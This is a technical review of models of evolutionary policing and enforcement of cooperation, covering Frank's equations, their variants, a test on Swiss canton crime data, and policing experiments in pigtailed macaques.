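Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, take a position between the two. They use "enforcement" for any action that evolves at least partly because it reduces selfish behaviour, which includes most policing. They agree that enforcement does not replace kin selection, because it has to benefit the enforcer or its relatives. But they point out that kin-selection explanations of cooperation usually leave enforcement out, and that experiments can test how much each contributes to cooperation. In one of their models, replicating molecules share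 a cell. Their common interest in the cell produces little cooperation directly, but it is enough to favour enforcement, which then produces a great deal. They add that enforcement is probably most important between unrelated partners, such as different species, where kin selection cannot produce self-sacrifice for the partner.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as kin selection. Among strangers r* is zero, so a policing member gains only through its own share of a better group. That gain is part of r, so one can call it kin selection even though no kin are involved. In a family of five full siblings, relatives contribute 0.4 to the total relatedness of 0.6. Brandvain and Wade's claim therefore fits families better than groups of strangers.

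Brandvain and Wade's argument also leads to a prediction about genes within a single family. When a female mates with several males, her offspring resemble one another more in the genes they got from her than in the genes they got from their fathers. For some genes, only the copy from one particular parent is active. Brandvain and Wade expect such copies to evolve towards harder competition when they come from fathers, and towards more policing in response when they come from mothers. The mothers' copies would meet both conditions that favour policing, because they would be closely related and would face severe competition that they did not cause. They did not test this prediction.

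### Lasting mixtures and a slow approach

Brandvain and Wade cite unpublished work by Brandvain for the full range of stable mixtures of police and civilians, but their published formula for full siblings is enough to construct one such mixture.

Suppose competitiveness stays at 0.7 and the cost of policing is 0.6. Selection then favours an average policing effort of about 0.27. Suppose also that a gene arises that adds 0.25 to a member's effort for each copy it carries. While the gene is rare, the population polices too little, so the gene spreads. If every member had two copies, everyone would police at 0.5, which is too much, and members without the gene would do better. The gene settles at a frequency of about 56%. Roughly a fifth of members then carry no copy and do no policing, half police at 0.25, and the rest police at 0.5. Selection does not remove the free riders.

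A mixture like this can last because the right mutations have to arise in the right order. A mutation that would move a population toward full policing may disappear if it arises before competitiveness is high enough for selection to favor it, and other sequences of mutations can take the population further from that end state. Brandvain and Wade therefore expect species, and even populations of one species, to differ in how much they compete and police. If so, two species with the same relatedness and cost of policing could police to different degrees, and comparing a few species would be a weak test of Frank's condition.

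### A test on Swiss cantons

Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, looked for the same pattern in police forces. Switzerland has 26 cantons, each with its own police but all under one federal criminal code, and the national statistics office collects figures on all of them. Kümmerli took three predictions from the theory:

- Without policing, groups with higher relatedness restrain themselves more.
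- Groups with lower relatedness invest more in policing.
- More policing leads to less selfish behaviour.

Kümmerli measured selfish behaviour by registered crimes per head, excluding drug and traffic offences, and policing effort by police spending per head. Nobody has measured genetic relatedness among the citizens of a canton, so Kümmerli built an index of similarity from population size and the proportion of foreigners, weighted equally. Cantons with few people and few foreigners score high. Population enters as a logarithm, so a tenfold difference counts the same among small cantons as among large ones.

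The extremes look much as the theory suggests. Geneva, with 453,300 people of whom 38.7% were foreigners, spent about 794 francs a head on police in 2008 and registered 141 crimes per thousand people in 2009. Appenzell Innerrhoden, with 15,700 people of whom 10% were foreigners, spent about 242 francs and registered 27. But cantons with similar scores can spend very different amounts. Uri and Nidwalden are both small, with about a tenth of the population foreign and about 30 crimes per thousand people, yet Uri spent 606 francs a head and Nidwalden 223.

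Kümmerli measured the correlations across cantons in three years. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that one quantity tends to be lower where the other is higher.

| Correlation | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | Change from 2005 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and similarity, allowing for police spending | −0.56 | −0.71 | −0.81 | not tested |
| Police spending and similarity | −0.59 | −0.53 | −0.54 | not tested |
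| Police spending and crime | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 | −0.44 |

Cantons whose residents were more alike had less crime and spent less on police in all three years, as the theory predicts. But cantons that spent more on police also had more crime, the reverse of the prediction. Kümmerli attributed this to governments spending more where crime is already high, a known problem in the economics of crime. To get around it, Kümmerli compared changes over time. In the 16 cantons that increased spending between 2005 and 2007, crime fell on average by 3.6 per thousand people. In the six that cut spending, it rose by 1.8 per thousand.

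The comparison of changes is the weakest of the results. It covers only 22 cantons and two years, and the change in spending accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the change in crime. The rise in crime in the six cantons that cut spending is smaller than its margin of error of 2.3 per thousand. Kümmerli's test of the difference between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.038, but it was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. It is still plausible that police reduce crime, because economists found the same using better natural experiments, such as police hiring before elections and the redeployment of officers after a terrorist attack. But an economist would expect police to deter crime without any theory of evolution, so the finding does little to support Frank's model.

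Kümmerli concluded that the data fully support all three predictions, but they are weaker evidence for the genetic model than that, mainly because the similarity index is a poor measure of relatedness. In Frank's model, population size affects relatedness only through 1/N, which is about 0.00006 in Appenzell Innerrhoden and 0.0000007 in Zurich, the largest canton. Both are practically zero, so the model predicts the same competitiveness in each. The proportion of foreigners is also a poor measure of kinship, because two Swiss citizens picked at random are not close relatives either.

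Kümmerli proposed two reasons why similarity might matter even though relatedness in modern societies is low. People may have evolved to cooperate with others who seem like themselves when they lived in small groups of kin, and may still do so when it no longer helps their relatives. Or similarity may indicate that people will meet again and that their reputations matter. In that case, people would restrain themselves because of reciprocity, which Frank's model leaves out.

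Police budgets also differ from policing effort in the model, where policing reduces the fitness of the member that does it, so a member that does none has an advantage over its neighbours. In a canton, the government sets the budget and funds it through taxes, so a citizen cannot easily avoid contributing. The simple model also predicts full policing or none, not spending that declines gradually as similarity rises. Larger cantons with more foreigners may differ from small ones in many other ways that affect crime, such as how urban they are. Kümmerli's analysis adjusted only for police spending, and even that adjustment is doubtful if crime itself drives spending.

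Kümmerli also cites an experimental study of economic games outside Switzerland that is consistent with the canton data. Players from larger communities punished others more. The study avoids the problem of police budgets because players chose for themselves whether to punish, but larger communities differ from small ones in more than kinship. Kümmerli warned against reading too much into correlations and suggested an experiment that varies how similar group members seem to one another, then measures how much they cooperate and police. Such an experiment would show whether similarity changes behaviour, but not whether people evolved to respond to it for the reasons in Frank's model.

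## What changes when the model's costs and benefits are altered

Frank's prediction that policing starts most easily among distant kin depends on his assumptions about the cost of policing and how much damage it prevents. El Mouden and colleagues changed both assumptions, as well as where the offspring of a successful group compete. They concluded that policing may be harder to evolve than biologists had thought.

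### A cost that stays the same in a ruined group

In Frank's equation, policing reduces an individual's fitness less when selfishness has lowered the group's productivity. When El Mouden and colleagues relaxed this assumption, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness.

A small change to Frank's equation illustrates why. Subtracting the cost from fitness, instead of from the member's share, makes it fixed:

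w = [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄][1 − (1 − ā)z̄] − ca

The cost c is now a fraction of 1, the fitness of members in a group without competition. This is only the simplest equation with a fixed cost, and the exact limits may differ in El Mouden and colleagues' models.

As before, a rare mutant with a policing effort of δ raises its group's productivity from r to r + rδ(1 − r) and gets an equal share of it. But the mutant now loses cδ outright, so its fitness is

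r + rδ(1 − r) − cδ

This is higher than r if

r(1 − r) > c

The factor r no longer cancels, because the cost does not shrink with relatedness. Policing can start only if r(1 − r) exceeds the cost, which is difficult among near-strangers as well as among near-clones. The product is at most 1/4, when r is 1/2, so policing cannot start at any relatedness if the cost is above 1/4.

If the cost is 0.1, relatedness must lie between about 0.11 and 0.89 for policing to start. Relatedness in a group of N strangers is 1/N, so policing can start in groups of up to eight strangers but not in larger ones. In a group of 20, a mutant with an effort of 0.1 raises productivity from 0.050 to about 0.055. With Frank's proportional cost, the mutant would lose 1% of that and still have more than 0.050. With the fixed cost, it loses 0.01, leaving about 0.045.

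The table compares the highest cost at which policing can start under the two assumptions.

| Group | Relatedness | Highest proportional cost | Highest fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 strangers | 0.200 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| 20 strangers | 0.050 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 100 strangers | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 100 half siblings | 0.258 | 0.74 | 0.191 |
| 100 full siblings | 0.505 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The fixed cost reverses the ranking of the three large groups. Among 100 strangers, policing can start only if it costs less than 1% of the fitness that members of a peaceful group have. Among 100 full siblings, the limit is 25 times as high.

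The two conditions are the same condition in different units. A fixed cost of c is a proportion c/r of what a member of a group without policing has. Substituting c/r for c in Frank's condition, r < 1 − c, gives r(1 − r) > c. The two conditions therefore differ in whether the cost falls when the group does worse.

Frank's version fits when what a member gives up to police is worth less in a group that is doing badly. An animal that gets all its food from a shared pasture loses an hour of grazing for each hour of policing, and an hour on a ruined pasture is worth little. A risk of death also fits, because an animal that dies loses its future, which is not worth much in a ruined group. But an animal that could spend the hour feeding outside the group's territory loses the same amount however badly its group is doing.

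Many real costs probably have one part that shrinks with the group's output and another that stays fixed. Even a small fixed part brings back a lower limit on relatedness. If nine tenths of a cost of 0.1 shrinks with output and one tenth is fixed, policing can start among 89 strangers but not among 90. Frank's prediction for very large groups of strangers therefore fails unless practically all of the cost shrinks with output.

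Similarity in policing alone could make up for this. Frank's 2009 model lets members' similarity in how much they police differ from their similarity in how hard they compete. With a fixed cost c, policing starts if relatedness in policing, multiplied by the population's competitiveness, is greater than c. If 20 members compete as strangers would and c is 0.1, relatedness in policing has to be above about 0.105, instead of the 0.05 expected by chance. Members who copied one another's policing but not their competitiveness could reach that threshold.

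### Policing that repairs only part of the damage

In Frank's equation, suppressing competition also prevents all the harm it would have done. Real policing may only take away a competitor's winnings after the harm is done. For example, herders who confiscate an overgrazing neighbour's extra milk do not get the grass back. El Mouden and colleagues found that full policing does not evolve if policing fails to recover everything the group loses to selfishness.

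To illustrate this, suppose that policing at a level a removes a proportion a of the gains from competing but only a proportion ea of the damage. If e is 1, policing prevents all the damage, as in Frank's model. If e is 0.5, full policing leaves half of the damage in place. Suppose also that policing reduces a member's fitness by the factor 1 − ca. Selection then favours a competitiveness of

z = (1 − a)(1 − r)/{(1 − ea)[1 − a(1 − r)]}

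If e is 1, the terms 1 − a and 1 − ea cancel, and competitiveness keeps rising as policing increases. If e is below 1, competitiveness falls to zero as policing approaches its maximum, because a competitor would gain almost nothing and still damage its group. Members who policed less would then do better, because they would avoid the cost of suppressing competition that no longer exists, so policing settles below its maximum. The table gives the results when relatedness and the cost of policing are both 0.1.

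| Damage that policing prevents | Policing effort | Group productivity | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| no policing | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Policing that prevents half of the damage still quadruples fitness. But the group produces less than half of what it could, and its members bear most of the cost of full policing.

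Frank had already found that policing can be incomplete for a different reason, in a 1996 version of the model that gives competing a direct cost. When policing is strong in that version, competitiveness falls, so policing has less to suppress. Frank reported that intermediate levels of policing are common there. With a relatedness of 0.05, and costs of 0.1 per unit for both policing and competing, policing settles at about 0.75.

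Even the place of the policing cost in the equation affects the outcome. In 1995 Frank subtracted the cost from the member's share. In the later versions the cost multiplies everything the member gets. If competing has no direct cost, the policing effort in the later versions settles at

a = 1/c − 1/(1 − r)

or at 1 if this is larger than 1. With a relatedness of 0.5 and a cost of 0.4, the result is 0.5, whereas the 1995 equation leads to full policing. Frank wrote in 1996 that the two versions have the same consequences. That is nearly true when policing is cheap: at a cost of 0.1, both lead to full policing at any relatedness up to about 0.89. When policing is expensive, the all-or-nothing result depends on a detail of the equation that has no obvious biological justification.

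### Offspring that compete with their own kin

Frank's model assumes that a productive group's extra offspring take places from the offspring of other groups. If the extra offspring stay near home instead, they mostly take places from one another, and much of the extra productivity is wasted.

El Mouden and colleagues studied this with an "open" model, in which theorists set relatedness and the strength of local competition separately, and a "closed" model, in which both follow from how the animals live and move. Their closed model was an island model, in which a population is divided into many groups, each with a limited number of breeding places. In each generation some of the young move to other groups at random, and the rest compete for places at home. If few leave, neighbours are more closely related but are also each other's main competitors. El Mouden and colleagues found that large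 groups and stronger competition among kin both disfavour policing.

A calculation of the open kind shows how local competition can do this. Let s be the proportion of competition that takes place among the young of the same group. A member's success is then its number of offspring relative to the average among its competitors, and a proportion s of those competitors come from its own group. Competitiveness without policing settles at (1 − r)/(1 − sr), which is higher than before, because spoiling the group's resource now also harms a member's nearest rivals. Policing with a fixed cost can start if

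c < (1 − s)r(1 − r)/(1 − sr)²

If s is zero, this reduces to the earlier condition, r(1 − r) > c, and policing can start in a group of five strangers if its cost is below 0.16. The limit falls to 0.099 if half of the competition is local and to 0.024 if nine tenths is. At a cost of 0.1, policing could start if s is zero but not if half of the competition is local.

Under Frank's proportional cost, the same calculation gives the opposite result. The limit becomes (1 − r)/(1 − sr), which for five strangers rises from 0.80 to 0.89 when half of the competition is local. Local competition makes members compete harder, which makes their groups poorer, and a proportional cost is smaller in a poorer group. The fixed cost is therefore the reason local competition makes policing harder to start in this example.

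### Why policing is easier to keep than to start

El Mouden and colleagues also found that "policing is maintained more readily than it invades". The fixed-cost equation shows one way this can happen. With that equation, selection favours more policing whenever rz is greater than c, so policing pays better when members are more competitive. The competitiveness that selection favours is

z = (1 − r)/[1 − a(1 − r)]

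which is also the formula in Frank's 2009 chapter. It rises from 1 − r without policing to (1 − r)/r with full policing. Putting these two values into the condition rz > c gives one requirement for starting and another for lasting. Policing starts if r(1 − r) is greater than c, but once it is complete it lasts if 1 − r is greater than c. The requirement for lasting is the same as Frank's original condition for starting.

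In a group of 20 strangers, policing cannot start if its cost is 0.1. If the population somehow reached full policing, though, competitiveness would rise to 19. If one member then stopped policing, its group's average effort would fall from 1 to 0.95, which would let through a twentieth of all competition. With competitiveness at 19, expressed competition would rise from zero to 0.95, and productivity would fall from 1 to 0.05. The member would save 0.1 by not policing but lose 0.95 from the fall in productivity.

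Between these extremes there is a threshold. Policing below it dies out, and policing above it grows until it is complete. If competitiveness keeps pace with policing, the threshold is

a = 1/(1 − r) − r/c

With a cost of 0.1, the threshold level of policing that a group must already have for more to evolve is about 0.01 for nine strangers, 0.55 for 20 and 0.91 for 100. Groups of nine are therefore only just unable to start policing. Groups of 20 strangers remain at a fitness of 0.05, although full policing would give them 0.90. A species could get past the threshold by evolving policing while its groups were small or closely related, and keeping it as they grew.

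This example depends on members reaching a competitiveness of 19, which they can do only if competing has no direct cost to them. If each unit of competitiveness also takes a tenth of a member's share, competitiveness among 20 strangers never exceeds about 1.9, whatever the level of policing. Policing would need a competitiveness of about 2.8 to make up for its fixed cost of 0.1, so it could neither start nor last. El Mouden and colleagues' finding may have other causes in their own models, but in this simple version established policing has an advantage because it has allowed fierce competition to evolve.

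For social insects too, Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of worker policing*, derived separate conditions for a gene for egg-eating to spread when rare and for it to persist once common.

### A reply from six biological systems

Ågren and colleagues acknowledged the criticism that Frank's assumptions made policing particularly likely to evolve. They built six models of particular systems, from molecules in early cells to insects that visit flowers, rather than adjusting his general equation. They wanted to know whether enforcement, their broader term for policing and similar behaviour, would evolve in all of them.

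A trait is defined as selfish if, without enforcement, it raises the fitness of its bearer and lowers the fitness of others. Enforcement must reduce the selfishness that the enforcer experiences. An enforcer can do this by making its partners behave less selfishly, as in Frank's model, or by interacting less with selfish partners. The definition excludes mechanisms that limit selfishness only by accident. For example, legumes cut off roots whose bacteria supply no nitrogen, but plants may have shed unproductive roots before they housed bacteria. If so, shedding roots became enforcement only when natural selection refined it to control the bacteria.

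In each model, Ågren and colleagues first let selfishness evolve alone, and it always spread and damaged the larger unit. They then let enforcement evolve and repeated the calculation for costs from 0 to 1 and a range of values of one other factor, such as relatedness.

The first of the two models that adapt Frank's equation describes replicating molecules in a cell. A molecule can attract a catalyst that gives it extra copies, or it can hold the catalyst without copying, which keeps the catalyst from the others. A molecule that enforces in this way gives up some of its own chance to compete, rather than part of its whole share. Enforcement then starts at any cost below 1, whatever the relatedness, and always becomes complete. When Ågren and colleagues removed the benefit to the whole cell from the equation, enforcement required a relatedness greater than 1, which is impossible.

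In the second model, the members are animals that breed in a group, like meerkats. They can punish others but do not police themselves, and punishment harms its target. Punishing is therefore less favorable among kin, because an enforcer harms its own relatives. For ten half siblings, with a punishment severe enough to stop a fully selfish animal from reproducing, policing can start if its cost is below 0.58 under the published condition, compared with 0.68 under Frank's equation. Intermediate levels of policing can also be stable in this model. Among strangers, policing can start at any cost below 1 in a group of any size, because enforcers keep competing freely while they suppress others.

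In both models, the cost still shrinks when the group does badly, an assumption that El Mouden and colleagues questioned. With a fixed cost to punishers, strangers could start policing only if that cost were below 1/N, or 0.1 in a group of ten. Frank's assumption is easy to defend for molecules in a cell, which have nothing to gain elsewhere, but harder to defend for animals that can feed or breed outside the group.

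In three other models, one party enforces cooperation on another:

- **Symbionts in early cells.** When two sex cells fused, the ancestors of mitochondria that each carried could kill the other's and so double their own transmission. Killing spreads if it costs the cell less than half its fitness. Once nearly all of them are killers, they destroy each other, and the cell has almost no fitness. A gene in the nucleus that destroys one parent's symbionts in advance prevents this. In simulations it took over at any cost below 1.
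- **Squid and glowing bacteria.** The bobtail squid houses bacteria whose light helps to hide it from predators. Light is expensive to make, so dark strains outgrow bright ones. A squid can harm dark bacteria with toxins, and selection favours this when the extra risk of being eaten outweighs the cost. At the values that Ågren and colleagues used as their example, enforcement can start against entirely dark bacteria if it costs less than 0.75. An effort of about 0.19 is enough to make light-production worthwhile for the bacteria.
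- **Flowers and nectar robbers.** Some insects bite through the side of a flower and take the nectar without carrying pollen. A plant can toughen its flowers, but it then makes fewer of them. High costs make this defence less effective: at a cost of 1, a plant visited only by robbers would stop at half of the maximum toughness.

The sixth model, of cancer, treats the suicide of damaged cells as enforcement.

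Enforcement could evolve in all six systems, over a wide range of costs. High costs made it less likely to evolve or less effective. In the squid and flower models, enforcement rose and fell in cycles for some parameter values. Once the bacteria glow or the insects stop robbing, there is no selfishness left to prevent, so selection favours spending less on enforcement until selfishness returns.

The reply only partly answers the criticism. The cost is fixed in the models of symbionts and squid, so enforcement can evolve even if its cost doesn't shrink in hard times. But in these models a single enforcer controls the outcome and receives the benefit directly. A squid that suppresses dark bacteria gets all of the extra protection, whereas a member of a group of 100 strangers gets only a hundredth of the benefit its policing adds. A fixed cost is so damaging to Frank's prediction because the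 benefit is shared in this way. None of the six models combines shared benefits among equals with a fixed cost, and none includes competition among related offspring for places at home. The criticism therefore stands for large groups of equal, unrelated members.

Ågren and colleagues also answered that costs can come down. They suggested that a system may try many forms of enforcement until it finds one with a low cost, and that enforcement costs little where one party is much more powerful than the others. Even if the cost is fixed, a method that cost 0.005 could start among 100 strangers, for whom the limit is about 0.01. But this argument supports a narrower claim, that low-cost policing evolves easily among strangers, and the cost then has to be measured in each species.

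Later work explored another way to make policing worthwhile. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, 2023) models human societies in which some people specialise in enforcement. These enforcers might take resources from the people they are supposed to protect and do nothing in return. In the model, enforcers can police one another through a reputation system and penalise those who fail to punish. This penalty can offset the cost of enforcing. But unlike members of Frank's groups, people need to know what others have done in the past.

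Other modellers assume that policing exists. *Modeling the Evolution of Collective Synchrony* (2026) simulates animals that attract mates by keeping time with one another, and includes policing because without it every member would end up cheating and the population would die out. That is a good reason to expect policing in any such population that survives, but it does not explain how the first police could have spread.

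## Who pays for policing: unequal members, free riders and punishment

Most of the models so far describe groups of equals, in which policing lowers everyone's fitness by the same amount. In many animal groups, some members are much stronger than others, and a few do most of the policing. Frank's 1996 article models this difference and also assumes that competing lowers the competitor's own fitness.

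### When competing has a cost

Fighting and guarding food take energy, so Frank's 1996 equation includes a cost, d, for each unit of a member's competitiveness:

w = (1 − ca − dz)[ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄][1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

The first term is the vigour a member has left after paying for policing and competing. The other two are its share of the group's resources and the group's productivity, as before. Selection favours more policing as long as

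rz/[1 − (1 − a)z] > c/(1 − ca − dz)

The left side is the proportion by which a member's extra policing raises productivity, per unit of effort. The right side is the proportion of the member's vigour that the extra policing uses up. The table shows both sides as policing spreads, with relatedness set to 0.05 and the costs of policing and competing both set to 0.1.

| Policing effort in the group | Competitiveness that selection favours | Gain from more policing | Loss from more policing |
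|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 1.68 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 1.57 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Competitiveness rises at first, as in the basic model. Under strict policing, though, nearly all of members' competitive effort is wasted, and each unit of it still has a fitness cost of d. Selection then favours competing less, and the gain from policing falls below its cost. Policing settles at about 0.75, where fitness is about 0.47, compared with 0.05 without policing and 0.90 if competing had no cost.

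Intermediate levels like this are common when competing is costly, so a group that suppresses only part of its competition will not necessarily go on to suppress all of it. The cost of competing also makes policing a little harder to start. In the example, the highest policing cost at which policing can start falls from 0.95 to about 0.77, because competition damages groups slightly less and members have less vigour to spare.

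### Small differences in strength, large differences in policing

Frank made members unequal by replacing the 1 at the start of the equation with each member's own resource level, 1 + α. A member with an α of 0.075 has 7.5% more resources than average, and one with −0.075 has 7.5% less. In the model, these differences come from luck or upbringing rather than genes, every group has the same mix of strong and weak members, and each member can adjust its behaviour to its own resources.

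Numerical solutions showed that strong and weak members compete equally hard but police very differently. If a* is the average policing effort, a member's own effort is

a* + α/c

Policing raises everyone's productivity by the same proportion, but a member with more vigour left loses a smaller proportion of it by policing. Strong members therefore police more, and weak members less, until all have the same vigour left. A member with a surplus of α reaches that level by putting the whole surplus into policing, which gives α/c units of effort.

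Frank's example uses the same costs and relatedness as the table. Half of each group has 7.5% more resources than average and the other half has 7.5% less. Each unit of policing costs 0.1, so a difference of 0.075 shifts a member's effort by 0.75 from the average, which is also 0.75. The stronger half therefore polices at 1.5 and the weaker half does not police. An individual's effort can exceed 1 because only the group's average determines how much the group suppresses competition. The stronger members end with 1.075 − 0.15 for policing − 0.16 for competing, and the weaker members end with 0.925 − 0.16 for competing. Both come to about 0.77. If each unit of policing cost 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same difference in resources would shift a member's effort by only 0.15.

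The weaker half benefits from policing without contributing to it, yet does no better than the stronger half, which does the policing. A strong member would also do worse if it stopped policing. In a group of 20 strangers, its own vigour would rise from about 0.77 to 0.92, but average policing would fall from 0.75 to 0.675 and productivity from 0.61 to 0.49, so its fitness would drop from about 0.465 to 0.448.

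The formula fails when members differ so much that it gives weak members a negative effort. Frank expected members below some cut-off to then do no policing and those above it to do more the more they had, but he had no proof.

Frank (2011) found the same pattern in *A general model of the public goods dilemma* for anything that costs its producer and benefits the whole group, such as an enzyme that a microbe releases to digest food outside its cell. When costs and benefits rise linearly, the average contribution is r/(1 + r), and each member contributes that average plus its surplus of resources or minus its deficit. Among five strangers the average is 0.167. A member with 10% more resources contributes 0.267, one with 10% less contributes 0.067, and both end up with the same fitness.

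This equality depends on each unit contributed costing the same. If each further unit costs more than the last, richer members still contribute more, but they keep part of their advantage. Contributions also shrink when a group does fairly well without the shared good. Frank suggested testing the theory by giving microbes access to different energy sources, since it predicts that the better-fed cells would evolve to contribute more.

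### Removing the police from a group of macaques

Frank's result raises the question of whether a few strong animals actually police on behalf of everyone else. Jessica Flack studied this in 1998 in a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques, a southeast Asian monkey, at a primate centre in Georgia, USA. When two macaques fight, a third sometimes steps between them, threatens both or approaches. The researchers counted such impartial interventions as policing.

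Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005), in *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species*, report 447 policing interventions by the 48 adults and near-adults in 156 hours. Of these interventions, 189 ended the fight or made it milder. Three males and the top-ranking female averaged 34.5 successful interventions each, or about 138 of the 189. The reported average for the other 44 animals is 5.8, but the total of 189 leaves about 1.2 each. Almost all of the policing by the three males and top-ranking female was in fights between animals unrelated to them.

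The researchers measured power by a silent display of bared teeth, which a macaque directs in peaceful moments at animals it usually yields to. An animal scored high if it received many displays from many senders. Power accounted for about 47% of the variation in how often animals policed, and the number of relatives an animal had in the group added almost nothing. Policing drew an aggressive response about once in 12 interventions, compared with once in seven when the intervener took sides, and powerful animals faced the least retaliation.

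The same team then tested what policing did for the group by removing three of its four police, all males (Flack, Krakauer and de Waal, 2005, *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*). Once every two weeks for 20 weeks, on a randomly chosen day, they shut the three males indoors for ten hours. The males could still see and hear the others but had very little physical contact with them. The fourth, the top-ranking female, stayed because removing her might have upset the ranking among the females. Observation began two hours after each removal, to let any stress subside. The researchers compared 78 hours of observation without the three males to 156 hours with them present.

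Without the males, the remaining 45 adults and near-adults fought more severely and made peace less often. Friendly contact followed 17% of conflicts instead of 25%. On the researchers' scale, the average intensity of aggression rose from 3.13 to 3.57 when animals intervened in others' fights, and from 2.47 to 3.08 when victims redirected aggression at bystanders. The animals bit more, joined one another's attacks more often, and groomed and played less.

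The number of fights changed much less, and works out at 7.1 an hour with the males present and 7.3 without them. The number of pairs involved in aggression rose more, from 15.4 to 17.0 an hour, so fights drew in more animals. These totals include fights involving the three males when they were present, so they understate the increase among the other animals.

With the males absent, low-ranking animals attacked their superiors less, and victims fought back about as often as before. This counts against the alternative explanation that the other animals were competing for the absent males' rank, because both behaviors should then have increased. The permanent removal of a sick, low-ranking female gave a rough comparison, and it worsened none of the measures affected by the males' absence.

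Removing the three males also left the other animals with fewer grooming and play partners. *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (Flack, Girvan and colleagues, 2006) compared removal days with data from ordinary days with the males deleted, so the drop does not include the loss of the males themselves as partners.

The experiment is good evidence that these three males kept order in this group. It is weaker evidence about macaques in general, because the statistical tests treat the 45 animals as separate cases although all of them lived through the same ten or so removals. It also measured behaviour only over single days, so it does not show whether others would have taken over the policing during a longer absence, or whether policing raised the number of surviving young, which is what productivity means in Frank's model.

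The results fit Frank's prediction that a few strong members will do most of the policing, but the mechanism appears to differ. In his model, each unit of policing uses the same resources whether a member is strong or weak, and strong members use up their whole advantage on it. Among the macaques, policing is less of a burden for more powerful animals, because others rarely retaliate against them. Flack, de Waal and Krakauer describe the burden on the most powerful as negligible, so these animals may keep their advantage while they police. Frank's 2003 review allows for this and adds that stronger members can more easily control weaker ones and have more to gain if they do most of the group's breeding.

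Policing may work differently in other macaques. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks*, a study of rhesus macaques, cautions that policing by a few may stabilise only societies in which power is as unequal as among pigtailed macaques. Flack, de Waal and Krakauer also cite reports that high-ranking rhesus and long-tailed macaques tend to make fights worse when they intervene. Beisner and McCowan (2013) studied seven large captive groups of rhesus macaques and argued in *Policing in Nonhuman Primates* that taking sides can also keep the peace, for instance when an animal supports an unrelated subordinate. Counting only impartial interventions would miss this kind of policing.

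Inequality of power may also be hard to build up gradually. In a simple model by Flack and colleagues, the strongest 1% of animals intervene in every fight. As power became more unequal, the average harm from conflict first rose and then fell. Moderately unequal animals still fight often, and the weaker one gets badly hurt. Fights become rare and intervention reliable only when power is very unequal. Flack and colleagues concluded that a society of near-equals could not easily reach the state in which policing works well.

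### Free riders and delayed rewards

Theorists often call a group member that leaves policing to others a second-order free rider, because it may cooperate in every other way.

Policing can persist despite free riders if each member who polices gets back enough of the benefit. In Frank's basic model, policing stops some of the damage as it happens, so a member benefits immediately, even if it leaves the group before the next season.

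Punishment often works more slowly. A punisher who drives out a thief risks a fight now, doesn't recover what was stolen, and benefits only later from a group with fewer thieves. If the punisher dies or leaves in the meantime, those who stay get the benefit. A free rider avoids the same risk whether the benefit comes early or late, but delay reduces the return that has to make up for the punisher's risk. Frank built a model of ostracism to show when the later benefit is enough.

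### Ostracism in two periods

In the ostracism model, members of a group interact in two periods. In the first, each member acts selfishly with probability z and cooperatively with probability 1 − z. Everyone's payoff is proportional to the group's average cooperation, 1 − z̄, and cooperating reduces a member's own fitness by a proportion d. In the 1996 equation, d is instead the loss from competing.

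Members who cooperate can also put an effort, a, into driving out selfish ones. This reduces their first-period payoff by the proportion caz̄, so punishing costs more when there are more selfish members to punish. The group expels each selfish member with probability A = (1 − z̄)ā, which is the proportion of cooperators multiplied by their average effort. An expelled member gets nothing in the second period. Those who remain behave as before, and their payoff is F = 1 − (1 − A)z̄, which is higher than in the first period because some selfish members have gone. K is the weight of the second period relative to the first. Fitness is then

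w = z[(1 − z̄) + K(1 − A)F] + (1 − z)(1 − d)[(1 − z̄)(1 − caz̄) + KF]

The part multiplied by z is what a member gets when it is selfish, and the rest is what it gets when it cooperates.

Without punishment, selfishness settles at z = 1 − r/[d(1 + r)], or at zero if cooperating is cheap enough for this to be negative. A rare member that punishes a little then spreads if

c < K(d − r)/(1 − d)

Higher relatedness again makes it harder for policing to evolve. As in the basic model, a high r raises both the punisher's share of the benefit and the absolute amount of fitness it loses by punishing. These effects cancel, leaving d − r. If d is below r, punishment cannot spread, however little fitness the punisher loses, because members cooperate enough without it.

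In groups of five strangers, relatedness is 0.2. If cooperating halves a member's fitness and both periods count equally, selfishness without punishment settles at two thirds, and fitness is 0.5556 on the model's scale. Punishment can start if its cost, c, is below 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. When c is 0.3, a rare member that punishes with an effort of 0.1 has a fitness of 0.5566, while its four companions, who do not punish, have 0.5578. As in the basic model, the punisher does worse than its companions but better than the population at large. When c is 0.9, the punisher's fitness is 0.5544, which is below the population's, so punishment dies out.

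If the second period counted for a tenth as much as the first, perhaps because most members die or move away in between, the limit on c would fall from 0.6 to 0.06. With no second period, punishment could not bring a net benefit. The basic policing model does not include this weighting of the second period.

Group size affects the result only through relatedness. Among strangers r is 1/N, so when both periods count equally, the limit on c rises from 0.6 in groups of five to 0.9 in groups of 20 and 0.98 in groups of 100. This reverses the common expectation that free riding makes punishment harder in large groups. As in the basic model, the result depends on punishers losing less when the group does badly. Their loss also depends on the proportion of selfish members rather than their number, which is reasonable only if the punishers share the work. A lone punisher among 98 selfish neighbours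 would probably lose much more.

### When punishment pays the punisher

In Frank's ostracism model, the benefit of punishing goes to the whole group. In *Cooperation and Punishment, Especially in Humans* (2004), Andy Gardner and Stuart West found that the most important factor is whether members who punish more receive more cooperation from others. This could happen if individuals cooperate more with partners who are likely to punish them. High relatedness works directly against punishment in their analysis, because a punisher who harms a relative harms copies of some of its own genes.

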